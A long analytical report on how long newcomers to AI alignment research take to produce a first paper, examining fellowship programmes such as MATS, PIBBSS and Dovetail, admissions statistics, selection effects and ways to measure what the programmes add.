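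Dovetail announced that five fellows would give talks between 31 January and 17 February 2026, about three months after the fellowship started. Santiago Cifuentes had the most clearly defined result. An earlier theorem showed that an agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. Cifuentes extended this to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Winter Cross planned to argue that robust policies must have a certain amount of structure. The other three talks were an introduction to an existing theory, a discussion of world models, and a discussion of the hypothesis that reward can express any goal.

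Cifuentes, like Wache, began with mathematics that someone else had set up. Starting this way probably affects ramp-up time more than whether the project is theoretical. A mathematician trying to weaken one assumption in a published theorem has a definite question on the first day, whereas someone asking what an agent is has to work out the question first.

### What physicists and mathematicians already know

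Dovetail requires mathematics at graduate level but no machine learning. One project it suggests, which someone trained in information theory could start immediately, is to extend a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd about the limits of control. In a simple example, a coin lies under a cup, and a machine can either leave it alone or turn it over. Heads and tails are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty. A machine that can't see the coin can't reduce that uncertainty, but one that can see it can always leave the coin heads up. In general, the theorem limits the extra uncertainty a controller can remove by observing a system to the amount of information it gains. The extension would cover several steps, in which the machine looks, acts and looks again. The second look may reveal some of the same information as the first, so adding the two amounts would count some of it twice.

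Dynamical systems theory, the study of how a state changes over time under a fixed rule, also applies to training neural networks. Each training step adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a small random sample of the data, which adds noise to the adjustments. At PIBBSS, Wesley Erickson studied what happens when this noise is heavy-tailed, so that a few steps are far larger than the rest.

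Statistical mechanics is the source of a more ambitious borrowing, singular learning theory. Physicists weight each possible state of a gas according to its energy and add up the weights. The negative logarithm of the sum gives the free energy, apart from a factor for temperature. Bayesian statisticians can do the same with a model's parameters, using its error on the data in place of energy. If the average error at parameters *w* is *L*(*w*), and φ(*w*) is how plausible those parameters were beforehand, the free energy after *n* data points is

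*F* = −log ∫ e^(−*nL*(*w*)) φ(*w*) d*w*.

A lower free energy means a better balance of fit and simplicity. In ordinary statistical models with *d* parameters, *F* is roughly *nL*(*w*₀) + (*d*/2) log *n*, where *w*₀ is the best parameter setting. The second term penalizes complexity. This formula assumes a single best setting, but neural networks usually have many.

A tiny network might predict *y* by multiplying an input *x* by two parameters, *a* and *b*. If *x* has no effect on *y*, any setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is perfect, so the best settings form a cross instead of a point. Sumio Watanabe, the mathematician who founded the theory, showed that the penalty is then λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n*. Here λ measures how quickly the volume of nearly perfect settings shrinks as the allowed error falls, and *m* corrects for places where branches meet, such as the centre of the cross.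 For this network, λ is 1/2 and *m* is 2. With a million data points, the penalty is about 4.3, whereas the ordinary formula, which counts parameters, gives 13.8 and makes the network look much more complex than it is.

A newcomer who knows this mathematics still has to find out whether it describes a real language model. The theory weights every setting of the parameters, whereas developers start from one setting and improve it step by step, which may produce a different result. To check the theory, a physicist has to learn how to train a network, save copies of it during training and estimate λ for each copy. PIBBSS's fellows evidently found such work difficult, since PIBBSS named technical support for experiments as something to improve.

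Newcomers also have to learn which questions matter. A physicist might prove a theorem about infinitely wide neural networks without knowing whether the result would help anyone detect a dangerous model. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* proposes making arguments about catastrophic risk from AI mathematically precise, which requires understanding those arguments well enough to decide which parts to formalise.

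### Joining an experiment or bringing a theory

Dewi Gould moved from theoretical physics to empirical alignment research. After a master's degree in theoretical physics, Gould completed a doctorate at Oxford in 2024 on symmetries in string theory and quantum field theory. In January 2025, Gould joined SPAR, a programme that matches newcomers with mentors for AI safety research, and about 11 months later, in December, presented a paper at a NeurIPS workshop on language and world models. Gould's CV doesn't link the paper to the SPAR project, and any study before January would make the path longer. By January 2026, Gould was working on ways to steer a model's activations and draw out any hidden abilities. None of this work requires string theory, and although mathematical training probably made the papers easier to read, Gould still needed the same programming tools as any other newcomer.

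Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory at PIBBSS from June 2024. He studied the free energy's constant term, which remains after the terms that grow with *n*. In an ordinary model, this constant depends on the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how well the data can distinguish between nearby parameter settings. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for φ, is proportional to the square root of the same determinant. In the two-parameter network, many settings make identical predictions, so the determinant is zero and neither the constant nor the prior is well defined. Liokumovich derived a constant for such cases and extended the prior to them.

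PIBBSS lists a presentation of this work but no paper, so he took more than six months from entry to first paper, even though he was an assistant professor who already knew how to prove theorems.

Other newcomers help to put these two cases in context:

| Newcomer | Type of work | Entry | Output | Time since entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gould, string theorist | Empirical | January 2025 | Workshop paper | 11 months |
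| Matthew Clarke, biomedical researcher | Empirical | June 2024 | Forum post; paper in preparation | about 6 months |
| Liokumovich, mathematician | Theory | June 2024 | Presentation; no paper listed | about 6 months |
| Léo Cymbalista, physics undergraduate | Theory | November 2025 | Talk; explainer almost finished | about 3 months |

Clarke found that the features identified by sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, tend to appear together in patterns instead of independently. Cymbalista was learning computational mechanics, which physicists use to find the least information about the past needed to predict a process. For example, in a random sequence of zeros and ones that never has two ones in a row, the last digit is enough. Cymbalista hoped to use the theory to define when one process is modelling another, which could help researchers tell whether an agent contains a model of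 the world.

Four people are too few to show which route is faster. Gould's 11 months and Liokumovich's six, with the work still unfinished, are consistent with either answer. The empirical route is more predictable, though, because Clarke could use existing models and tools and count which features appeared together, whereas Liokumovich had to prove something nobody had proved before.

### Why a short deadline suits theory poorly

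Altair gives a similar explanation for Dovetail's lack of papers. In an empirical project, a fellow can train a small model, run an experiment and analyse it within three months, and even an unexpected result often makes a coherent paper. If a new training method fails to reduce deception in five models, the fellow can report the five measurements. A mathematician who fails to prove a conjecture may not have disproved it either. A negative theoretical result is publishable only if it is itself a theorem, such as a proof that no method of a certain kind can work.

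Choosing definitions also takes time. A fellow might define a world model as anything inside an agent that carries information about its surroundings, but then a thermometer has one. The fellow could also require the agent to predict the effects of its actions, but would then have to decide how accurately and over what period. A strict enough requirement would exclude every real agent. Each attempt may take a week or more, and the discarded ones look like no progress because only the final definition appears in a paper.

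Explainers partly solve this problem. They give a fellow something to finish, expose gaps in the fellow's understanding and may help others, whether or not a forum post counts as a research contribution. But Altair acknowledges that they take time from original results. He also attributes the lack of papers partly to his own skill, because others have produced similar research in three months. He says he had gone three years without producing a result, so he had less experience than someone like Nanda of which problems a newcomer could finish.

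Some organisations have responded with longer appointments or more preparation. Principles of Intelligence offers two-year postdoctoral positions in the mathematics of AI at the Fields Institute in Toronto. Iliad's *Announcing* describes an intensive course for mathematicians, theoretical physicists and theoretical computer scientists, which can lead to a three-month fellowship run with Principles of Intelligence. The course lets fellows do some of the learning before the three months begin. Another option is to keep theorists close to experiments. clem_acs, who led a PIBBSS fellowship and is unusually optimistic about open-ended theory, believes such theory benefits hugely from contact with empirical work.

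### The pivot penalty

Much larger studies have followed researchers who change field. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill and colleagues analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015. For each paper, they measured the distance between the journals it cited and those the author had cited over the previous three years. The distance is 0 if the mix of journals is identical and 1 if there is no overlap. If 80% of a physicist's past citations were to journal A and 20% to journal B, a new paper that cited A and a machine-learning journal equally would have a distance of about 0.3, and one that cited only machine-learning journals would have a distance of 1.

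Papers' impact fell steeply with distance from their authors' earlier work. About 7% of the closest papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of the most distant. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that this penalty appeared across fields and career stages and has grown over time. The penalty also appeared when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, pushed or drew people into new subjects, so it can't come only from struggling researchers choosing to leave their fields.

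These results are a reason for caution about expecting an established physicist to produce work of the same standard immediately. The study measures the impact of published papers, so it doesn't show how long the physicist will take to write a first paper in the new field. The results also don't apply to software engineers or undergraduates with no earlier papers to compare. The average covers mostly established fields. Newcomers to a young field have less to catch up on and fewer experts to compete with, but that alone doesn't show that the penalty disappears.

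A mentor might reduce the penalty for changing field. Some of that penalty seems to come from leaving behind expertise, reputation and contacts, and a mentor can lend a fellow all three. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) found tentative evidence of this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, which analysed 171,347 applications for doctoral places at one large American university. Applicants who had changed field were less likely to get in, but a recommendation from someone in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. This difference was statistically significant on two measures of distance between fields, but not on the main one. The study also covers only admission, not the quality of later research.

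Their results for students who enrolled apply more closely to fellows. At any given time, the average student who had changed field was 10.7% less likely to graduate than a comparable student who hadn't. If the chance of graduating were constant over time, this would mean taking about 12% longer, or seven extra months on a five-year doctorate. But few people graduate in the first years and many do soon afterwards, so the typical delay is probably shorter. The two groups published about the same amount and received similar numbers of citations. Changing field early may therefore delay people somewhat without making their research less influential, at least if they are good enough to be admitted.

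### Newcomers with ideas that insiders lack

*Nature*'s editors responded to the pivot study by arguing that science should encourage people to explore new fields. As Xiang and colleagues point out, physicists who moved into biology brought quantitative methods that helped to launch molecular biology, and psychologists changed how economists understand decisions. A field can benefit from many such moves even if most of the people who make them do less well than they would have in their original field. One successful move may give hundreds of other researchers something to build on, and a comparison of average citations would largely miss this.

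Famous successes are weak evidence of the next physicist's chances. Xiang and colleagues looked at the top 20% of students in each cohort by publications and by citations. They found no consistent sign that students who had changed field were overrepresented there, as we would expect if changing field were a gamble with occasional large rewards.

Insiders' expertise can also lose value. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning after 2012. Those who stayed closer to their earlier topics published more papers but had less impact per paper, and previously successful researchers were slower to change. A similar shift in alignment research could narrow the gap between experienced researchers and newcomers. But everyone in the study already worked in machine learning, so the results may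 not apply to a physicist who is new to it.

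## Who gets in and what they did beforehand

The ramp-up times given so far make newcomers look faster than they are, for two reasons. Most applicants are rejected, and mentors pick those who look ready to do research within weeks, so the times describe that small group and not physicists or engineers in general. Most of the figures also count from a programme's first day, when some fellows have already been preparing for years.

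### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

The best evidence on admissions comes from the same unsigned analysis as the MATS publication counts. For the summer 2026 programme, *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
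| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The accompanying text rounds the figures for the last two stages to 600 applicants and 120 offers. The 600 seems to cover only applicants for empirical research, of whom the table lists 638.

A language model did the first screening and then graded the remaining applications against a set of rubrics. Mentors' streams reviewed only the applicants who reached the last stage, and each stream ranked those it was willing to take. Of the 189 people ranked by at least one stream, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

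### A discount for distant research

The grades for empirical research were combined into a single score, which decided most places at the last stage. *Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's research experience directly matches the streams they applied to, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant. Technical skills are weighted 50% for machine-learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. The score runs from 0 to 4.

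Suppose a physicist gets 4 each for research skills and mathematics, 3 for soft skills, 2 for software engineering and 1 for machine-learning engineering. Her technical grade is 1.9. With the same skills, she would score 3.1 if her research counted as directly relevant, but 2.3 if it counted as distant. Applicants for empirical research who reached the last stage averaged about 2.5, according to *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*. The discount for distant research therefore moves her from well above that average to slightly below it.

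The discount doesn't affect a software engineer with no research experience, but full marks for software engineering add only 0.42 points, about half of what the physicist loses.

MATS may have good reasons for the discount, since a 12-week project leaves little time to learn a new field and someone who has already studied language models can start sooner. But the weights came from judgement, and the only test of the discount was whether other values would better predict which applicants the streams ranked. Other values were hardly any better, which suggests that the discount roughly matches mentors' preferences. The test didn't measure whether people from distant fields do worse research once they arrive.

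Mentors also seem to have given mathematics more weight than it has in the formula. In a regression on the 480 last-stage applicants, of whom streams ranked 65, mathematics had about three times its official weight and machine-learning engineering had none. A mathematician who gets past the scoring stage may therefore have a better chance than the formula implies.

### Whom the referees worked for

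The analysis has no admission rates for physicists or software engineers, but applicants' referees give some indication of who gets in. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts each applicant's referees (up to two) by where they worked. The last column below is recalculated to leave out 412 applicants with no classified referee, because streams ranked only three of them and including them would make every type of referee look helpful.

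| Referee's workplace | Applicants | Ranked by a stream | Ranked among others with a referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| University, other science or mathematics | 444 | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| Company outside AI | 296 | 4.4% | 11.6% |

Applicants with a referee from an ordinary company, as many software engineers would have, were ranked less than half as often as the others. Those with a referee from another science did about average. Some of the 296 wanted to do policy research, which had a lower success rate, so mentors' views of engineers can't explain the whole gap.

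The best referee to have was someone who already worked in AI safety. An applicant with such a referee has probably done a project or course in the field.

### A cohort that learns nothing

Selection alone can produce a high publication rate. Suppose that 2,200 people apply for 120 places, and that 220 of them could publish within six months if they had a mentor. The programme supplies mentors but teaches nothing that would enable the other 1,980 to publish in that time. It is fairly good at identifying able applicants, and admits them at eight times the rate of the rest.

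If *r* is the admission rate for the 1,980, the rate for the 220 is 8*r*, and the two groups together have to fill 120 places:

220 × 8*r* + 1,980 × *r* = 120

This simplifies to 3,740*r* = 120, so *r* is 3.2% and 8*r* is 25.7%. The programme admits about 56 of the able applicants and 64 of the others. All 56 publish, and they make up 47% of the cohort.

The programme could truthfully announce that nearly half its fellows publish within six months. A typical applicant who took this as her own chance would greatly overestimate it, because her chance with a mentor was 10% before she applied and the programme has not changed it. The programme would also have turned away 164 people who could have published, almost three for every one it admitted.

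The result depends on how common able applicants are and how well the programme picks them out:

| Share of applicants who could publish | Admitted at 4 times the rate of others | 8 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% of the cohort publish | 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 31% | 47% | 64% |
| 20% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

MATS is plausibly about eight times as likely to select applicants who are able to publish as those who aren't. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that streams ranked 28.7% of the top fifth of empirical applicants by score and about 3.7% of everyone else, a ratio of nearly eight to one. If the score is only loosely related to the ability to publish, able applicants have a smaller advantage than that ratio suggests. Mentors also saw things that the score left out, which could have helped them find more of the able applicants.

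Much weaker selection could explain MATS's publication rate, which is about 27% of fellows after six months. If 10% of applicants could publish in that time with a mentor, admitting them at 3.3 times the rate of the others would produce the same figure without any teaching. A programme that taught its fellows a great deal could also have a 27% publication rate, so the figure doesn't show whether fellows learn a lot at MATS or nothing.

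The applicants aren't typical career switchers either. Most physicists never apply to an alignment fellowship, and those who do have at least heard of the field, decided they want to work in it and completed a long form. The share who could publish within six months may therefore be lower among all physicists than among those who apply.

### Applying more than once

Of the 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 who said whether they had applied to MATS before, 567 had. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the last stage, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants. Of the 188 ranked applicants whose history is known, 86 had applied before, so nearly half the people mentors wanted had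 already tried to get in at least once.

The analysis concludes that returning applicants gain their advantage mostly by clearing the early stages, but this depends on measuring the gap as a ratio, which narrows later on from about 2.4 to 1.8. In percentage points, the gap widens slightly, from 9 to 11. The two groups had almost the same average score at the last stage, 2.51 and 2.44, so mentors were responding to something the score didn't measure. Some returning applicants may have learned a lot since their rejection, and others may have only just missed a place the previous time. The application form didn't ask which round they had tried, so nobody can separate these explanations.

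An applicant's earlier, unsuccessful attempt should count towards their ramp-up time. The summer 2026 programme started about 21 weeks after the winter one. For someone rejected in winter and admitted in summer, counting from the successful application therefore understates the time to a first paper by at least 21 weeks. If that applied to 46% of a cohort, it would add about ten weeks to the cohort's average. This is a minimum, since some people are rejected in several rounds.

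### Fellowships before and after

A manual review of 647 current and former participants in nine AI safety fellowships found that 12.4% had done another fellowship earlier and 11.1% did another one later. Thirteen people had done others both before and after. The nine include programmes in policy and journalism, so the rates for technical research may differ. Among the 218 people from MATS, 15.1% had done an earlier fellowship and 6.9% did a later one. Thirteen people moved directly between MATS and SPAR, the mentoring programme that Dewi Gould took part in, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA.

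An earlier fellowship adds its own length, plus the gap after it, to the time a career switcher takes to produce research. For the engineer who took ARENA's seventh course and then joined LASR Labs, counting from the first day at LASR Labs would leave out 28 weeks.

A second fellowship makes it harder to measure how long a first paper takes. Suppose someone spends three months in one programme without publishing, waits three months, and then writes a paper during three months in another. The second programme can report a first paper within three months, although it came nine months after she started the first programme. The first programme will record no publication unless it keeps tracking her. Some people take a second fellowship to try a different kind of work, so it doesn't always mean that the first one failed.

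Both percentages are probably too low. The review included people who were still in their fellowships and had not yet had a chance to do another. People can also leave short courses off their online profiles, and they seldom list evenings spent on tutorials.

MATS could fill part of this gap. Its summer 2026 application asked how long people had been involved with AI safety, and *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found a usable answer for 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants. The analysis used these answers only to test whether streams were more likely to rank applicants with longer involvement, and they were, slightly. Matching the answers to the publication tracker in a year or two would show how long the fellows who answered took to go from first involvement to first paper. That is much closer to what a career switcher wants to know than any figure MATS has published.

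### A coding test that predicted admission and little else

Some evidence suggests that application data doesn't predict how well fellows do, though it should if admissions picked out the people who went on to do the best research. The most striking evidence concerns a coding test that MATS used for its winter 2024–25, summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts.

*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* measures how well the test predicted admission using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher on the test than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the test predicted admission no better than a coin toss, and 1 means every admitted applicant outscored every rejected one. The other column gives the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings of fellows during the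 programme, which can range from −1 to 1.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Applicants who did well on the test were much more likely to get in, but mentors didn't rate them higher than other fellows. With about 70 fellows in a cohort, each correlation between test scores and mentor ratings has a margin of error of roughly ±0.24, so a weak positive relationship could have gone unnoticed in any one cohort.

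Mentors rated only the people who got in, and most of those had good test scores. When everyone in a group has similar scores, the scores can't explain much of the difference between them, a problem called range restriction. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that the test is useless, although that is more or less the analysis's conclusion.

The size of the effect can be calculated in a simple case. Let ρ be the correlation between test score and research performance among all applicants, and let *u* be how spread out the scores of the admitted are compared with those of all applicants. If selection depends on the test alone and the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation among the admitted is

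ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²).

If the true correlation among all applicants is 0.4 and fellows' scores are half as spread out as applicants' scores, the correlation among fellows is 0.21. A test that would be fairly useful for choosing among all applicants then looks weak when judged only on those who got in.

That doesn't explain why two of the three correlations are negative. They could be due to chance, but selecting applicants on several qualities at once can also produce negative correlations. An applicant with a poor coding score gets in only if she is strong in another way, such as her research record. If that other quality matters more to mentors than coding does, the fellows with the lowest test scores may be among the best. A physicist who programs slowly but gets into MATS is therefore likely to be an unusually good researcher, and her progress is a poor guide to how other physicists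 who program slowly would do.

*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in the winter 2026 ratings, fellows with a referee from another science averaged 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the rest. Fellows with an academic referee in AI or machine learning were rated half a point below the others. Only nine fellows had a referee from another science, so their higher average could easily be chance.

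### Noise or similarity

The rest of the application predicts ratings somewhat better than the coding test does. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports a regression of mentors' ratings on test scores, education, experience and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' grades. It explained 8% of the variation in ratings in the first cohort, 34% in the second and 26% in the third, where 0% is no better than predicting the average rating for every fellow and 100% is perfect prediction.

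Even these low figures are too high. The regressions were fitted to groups of 55 to 67 fellows and tested on the same people, and in groups that small, random predictors would appear to explain some of the variation. The analysis appears to have used five predictors for the winter 2024–25 cohort and nine for each of the others. With that many predictors, random data would appear to explain about 9% of the variation for winter 2024–25, 14% for summer 2025 and 17% for winter 2026. The 8% is therefore no better than chance. A standard correction for the number of predictors reduces the other two figures to roughly 23% and 12%.

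One reading is that selection is noisy. Applications may contain little information about who will do good research, and a fellow's success may depend more on whether the project works and how well she gets on with her mentor. In that case, many rejected applicants would have done just as well as those who got in.

The other possible explanation is that applications are informative, but the people admitted are too similar for differences to show. The ratings exclude everyone with a weak application, and it is much harder to tell a very good applicant from an excellent one than to tell either from a poor one.

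Some of the summer 2026 results fit the second reading. The score's AUC for being ranked by a stream was 0.82 among all empirical applicants but 0.68 among those who had reached the last stage. The first figure is inflated because a low score kept most people from reaching a stream, but the drop still shows how much weaker a predictor can look after selection. The same problem affects *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, which found almost no correlation between the score and results on a five-hour engineering test given by a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. All 87 people who completed the test had already passed several stages.

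An introductory fellowship run by Yale EA, an effective altruism group, faced this problem to a lesser degree. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* acknowledges that range restriction may have mattered in rounds when the group interviewed about 40 people for about 15 places. In the spring rounds, it interviewed 22 and admitted most of them, so those rounds are a fairer test of application scores. But an introductory course is much less demanding than a research fellowship, so the results may not carry over.

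Neel Nanda's applicants give some support to the noisy reading. Twenty-three people who had been through his training also applied through the main summer 2026 process. Streams ranked five of the nine who cleared the score's cut and eight of the 14 who fell below it, which is practically the same rate. Nanda may have ranked many of them himself after watching them do research for weeks. If so, someone with much better information than an application provides wanted more than half of the people the score would have eliminated. Those people had all passed his 12-hour task, so they aren't typical of low scorers.

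Application data from four cohorts seem to give some indication of which fellows went on to publish. The predictions had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78, measured on the same people used to fit them. Much of the predictive information is whether fellows had published before, which is direct evidence of a selection effect.

### What would happen if programmes admitted more people

A funder who wants more alignment researchers might pay for twice as many places. If programmes can't reliably predict which applicants will do well, the additional fellows should do nearly as well as the current ones, provided there are enough good mentors. If current fellows do well because programmes pick the strongest applicants, the additional fellows will take longer to produce research and a smaller share of them will publish.

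In the invented programme, 2,080 applicants remain after the 120 places are filled, and 164 of them (7.9%) are able. If the programme admits another 120 and still selects able applicants at eight times the rate of the others, 41% of the new group will publish, compared with 47% of the original group. If it can no longer tell the remaining applicants apart, only about 8% will.

MATS's growth so far looks reassuring but is only weak evidence on this. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, but MATS didn't have to accept a larger share of applicants in that time. Based on the application totals in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the number of fellows was about 7.6% of applicants in summer 2024, 6.7% in both summer 2025 and winter 2026,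 and 5.4% in summer 2026. Mentors may also adjust their standards to the fellows they have, which would keep the averages steady whoever got in.

The analysis instead recommends automatically rejecting roughly the bottom 30% to 40% of applicants by last-stage score, on the grounds that streams almost never rank them. The table in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts this. Streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third-lowest tenth, compared with 38% of the highest. Rejecting the bottom 40% would have removed about 33 of the 130 ranked applicants in that table, or a quarter. It would especially hurt career switchers, because the relevance discount lowers their scores.

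In summer 2026, MATS advanced 14 applicants who had fallen below the score's cut to the last stage because their coding results were in the top tenth. Streams ranked five of them, or 36%, compared with 19% of all last-stage applicants in empirical research, although 14 people are too few to be confident of the difference. MATS could go further by admitting a few applicants whose research was excellent but on distant topics, then comparing their ratings and publications with those of other fellows.

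After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS reported that highly selective hiring keeps promising candidates out of the field, and that AI automation is raising the standard people have to meet. More fellowship places wouldn't remove this later obstacle. A fellow who needs a year to produce a first paper may run out of money before an employer sees it.

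## How much time the programmes themselves save

A fellow who publishes a paper five months after starting a programme has saved nine months if she would otherwise have taken fourteen, but only one month if she would have taken six. Publication records show only the five months. Nobody can observe how long she would have taken without the programme (her counterfactual), so an evaluator has to either ask her to guess or estimate it from what similar people did.

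A comparison of accepted and rejected applicants should time both from the admission decision. MATS finished sending its Autumn 2026 decisions about eight weeks before the programme began, so a rejected physicist could have started her own project while an accepted one was still waiting. Counting from the programme's first day would leave out this wait.

Some fellows would never have published alone, so it's safer to compare the shares who have published by a given month, as in these invented figures:

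| | Published after 12 months | Published after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 40% | 70% |
| Programme A | 60% | 70% |
| Programme B | 60% | 85% |

After a year, programmes A and B look equally good. By the end of the second year, it's clear that A only helped people publish sooner, while B also led to papers from people who would otherwise have published nothing in those two years.

A programme may benefit the field less than it benefits the fellow. If the mentor supplies the problem and would otherwise have given it to the next applicant, that applicant might have written a similar paper.

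### What MATS alumni reported in 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. A fifth of the respondents had a PhD, and 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a post on LessWrong (45%).

MATS then asked what difference the programme had made to these publications. It reports the results as shares of "respondents", but only about 49 of the 72 had published anything, so the last column is based on the assumption that the shares are of those 49.

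| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| "Possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS | 78% | 38 |
| Happened more than six months sooner | 10% | 5 |
| Happened one to six months sooner | 14% | 7 |
| Was of "much higher" quality | 8% | 4 |

The shares add up to 110%, so some people chose more than one answer. At most 12 of the 49 reported a gain in months. If each of them gained only the minimum for their answer, the total is 37 months, or about three weeks per published respondent. But this average leaves out any gain for the largest group, people whose work might not otherwise have appeared, so the survey can't be used to calculate an average time saved.

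The 78% is hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" with "probably". Suppose "possibly" means a 30% chance that the publication wouldn't have happened, and "probably" a 75% chance. If 30 of the 38 people chose "possibly" and eight chose "probably", we would expect about 15 of the 49 publications to depend on MATS. If the numbers were the other way round, we would expect about 25.

The answers are also guesses about how the year would have gone without MATS. An alumna may remember her mentor rescuing her project, but she doesn't know whom she would have met if MATS had rejected her. Gratitude might lead her to give MATS too much credit, or pride in her own work might lead her to give it too little. People who had left the field were probably less likely to answer, which would make the results look better. The 38 people are only 24% of all alumni, even if every "possibly" is counted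 as a yes.

About 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters says this may be the survey's most significant finding, because people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. Her argument is plausible, but people might also work unpaid because they can't get the same mentor anywhere else. MATS did conclude that it was paying more than it needed to. Based on alumni feedback, it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after the summer 2023 programme.

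### Alumni who thought MATS had cost them something

MATS also asked alumni whether the programme had made any outcome worse. Many said no, but a former machine-learning engineer thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job, where the technical problems were harder and the work was slower and less high-level than at MATS. Another said they would probably have spent more time learning to code without MATS, though they expected the total to even out later.

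These people may have published sooner but become worse engineers than they would have otherwise. That matters for anyone who wants to join a large industry lab, where newcomers need strong engineering skills. A third alumnus wished they had attended a year later, because they had since learned more machine learning at ARENA. Taking a place before they were ready could have delayed such a person's good work. MATS published only a selection of comments, without a count, so it isn't clear how common such losses were.

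The survey is also old. Its respondents had shorter extensions, fewer mentors per fellow and much weaker AI coding tools than recent cohorts. They also had fewer alternatives to MATS. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research programmes in 2026. Someone MATS rejects today can more easily find another place, so MATS may now save its fellows less time even if it has become a better programme.

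### No published comparison group

Thomas-Walters looked for better evidence from 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, PIBBSS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published data on a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She checked each figure herself but used AI for the initial search, so she could have missed an obscure report. No programme produced one in the comments on her post.

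Unpublished work may exist. Ryan Kidd of MATS said that the funder Coefficient Giving had conducted several detailed internal investigations of MATS, and that MATS was updating its own impact analysis. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, said it aimed to include a comparison group for its next cohort. Chris Clay, who compiled *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a review of alumni from nine fellowships, was looking for collaborators to study counterfactual impact.

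The nearest example comes from outside alignment research. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes a 2023 residential programme for teenagers interested in doing good with their careers. Three months after the programme, Leaf compared accepted applicants with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them. It found some evidence of positive changes, but less than it had hoped for given the cost, and it stopped prioritising residential programmes. A small organisation can evidently run such a study and act on a disappointing result.

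### Three comparisons and how many people they need

Suppose that 40% of applicants would publish within a year of the decision without a fellowship, and 60% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a simple experiment needs about

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94

people in each group, or roughly 190 in total. If the fellowship raised the rate only to 50%, the total would be about 770.

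| Comparison | Whose gain it estimates | People needed for a rise from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Just above and just below the cut-off | Applicants at the cut-off | about 760 |
| Random choice among near-equal applicants | Everyone in the draw | about 190 |
| Admitted people who came and who declined | Admitted people, if the two groups are alike | about 50 who declined and 1,000 who came |

#### Applicants around the cut-off

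If publication rates rise steadily with application scores but jump at the cut-off, the jump is an estimate of what the programme adds. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The evaluator has to separate the jump from the slope, which is difficult because the score also determines who gets in. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cut-off, the study needs four times as many people as an experiment, which is where the figure of 760 comes from.

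The programme already has the scores, so it doesn't have to change anything. Thomas-Walters suggests using public records to check who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and who had published. Programmes would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their data this way. Public records also tend to miss forum posts, the most common kind of publication in the MATS survey.

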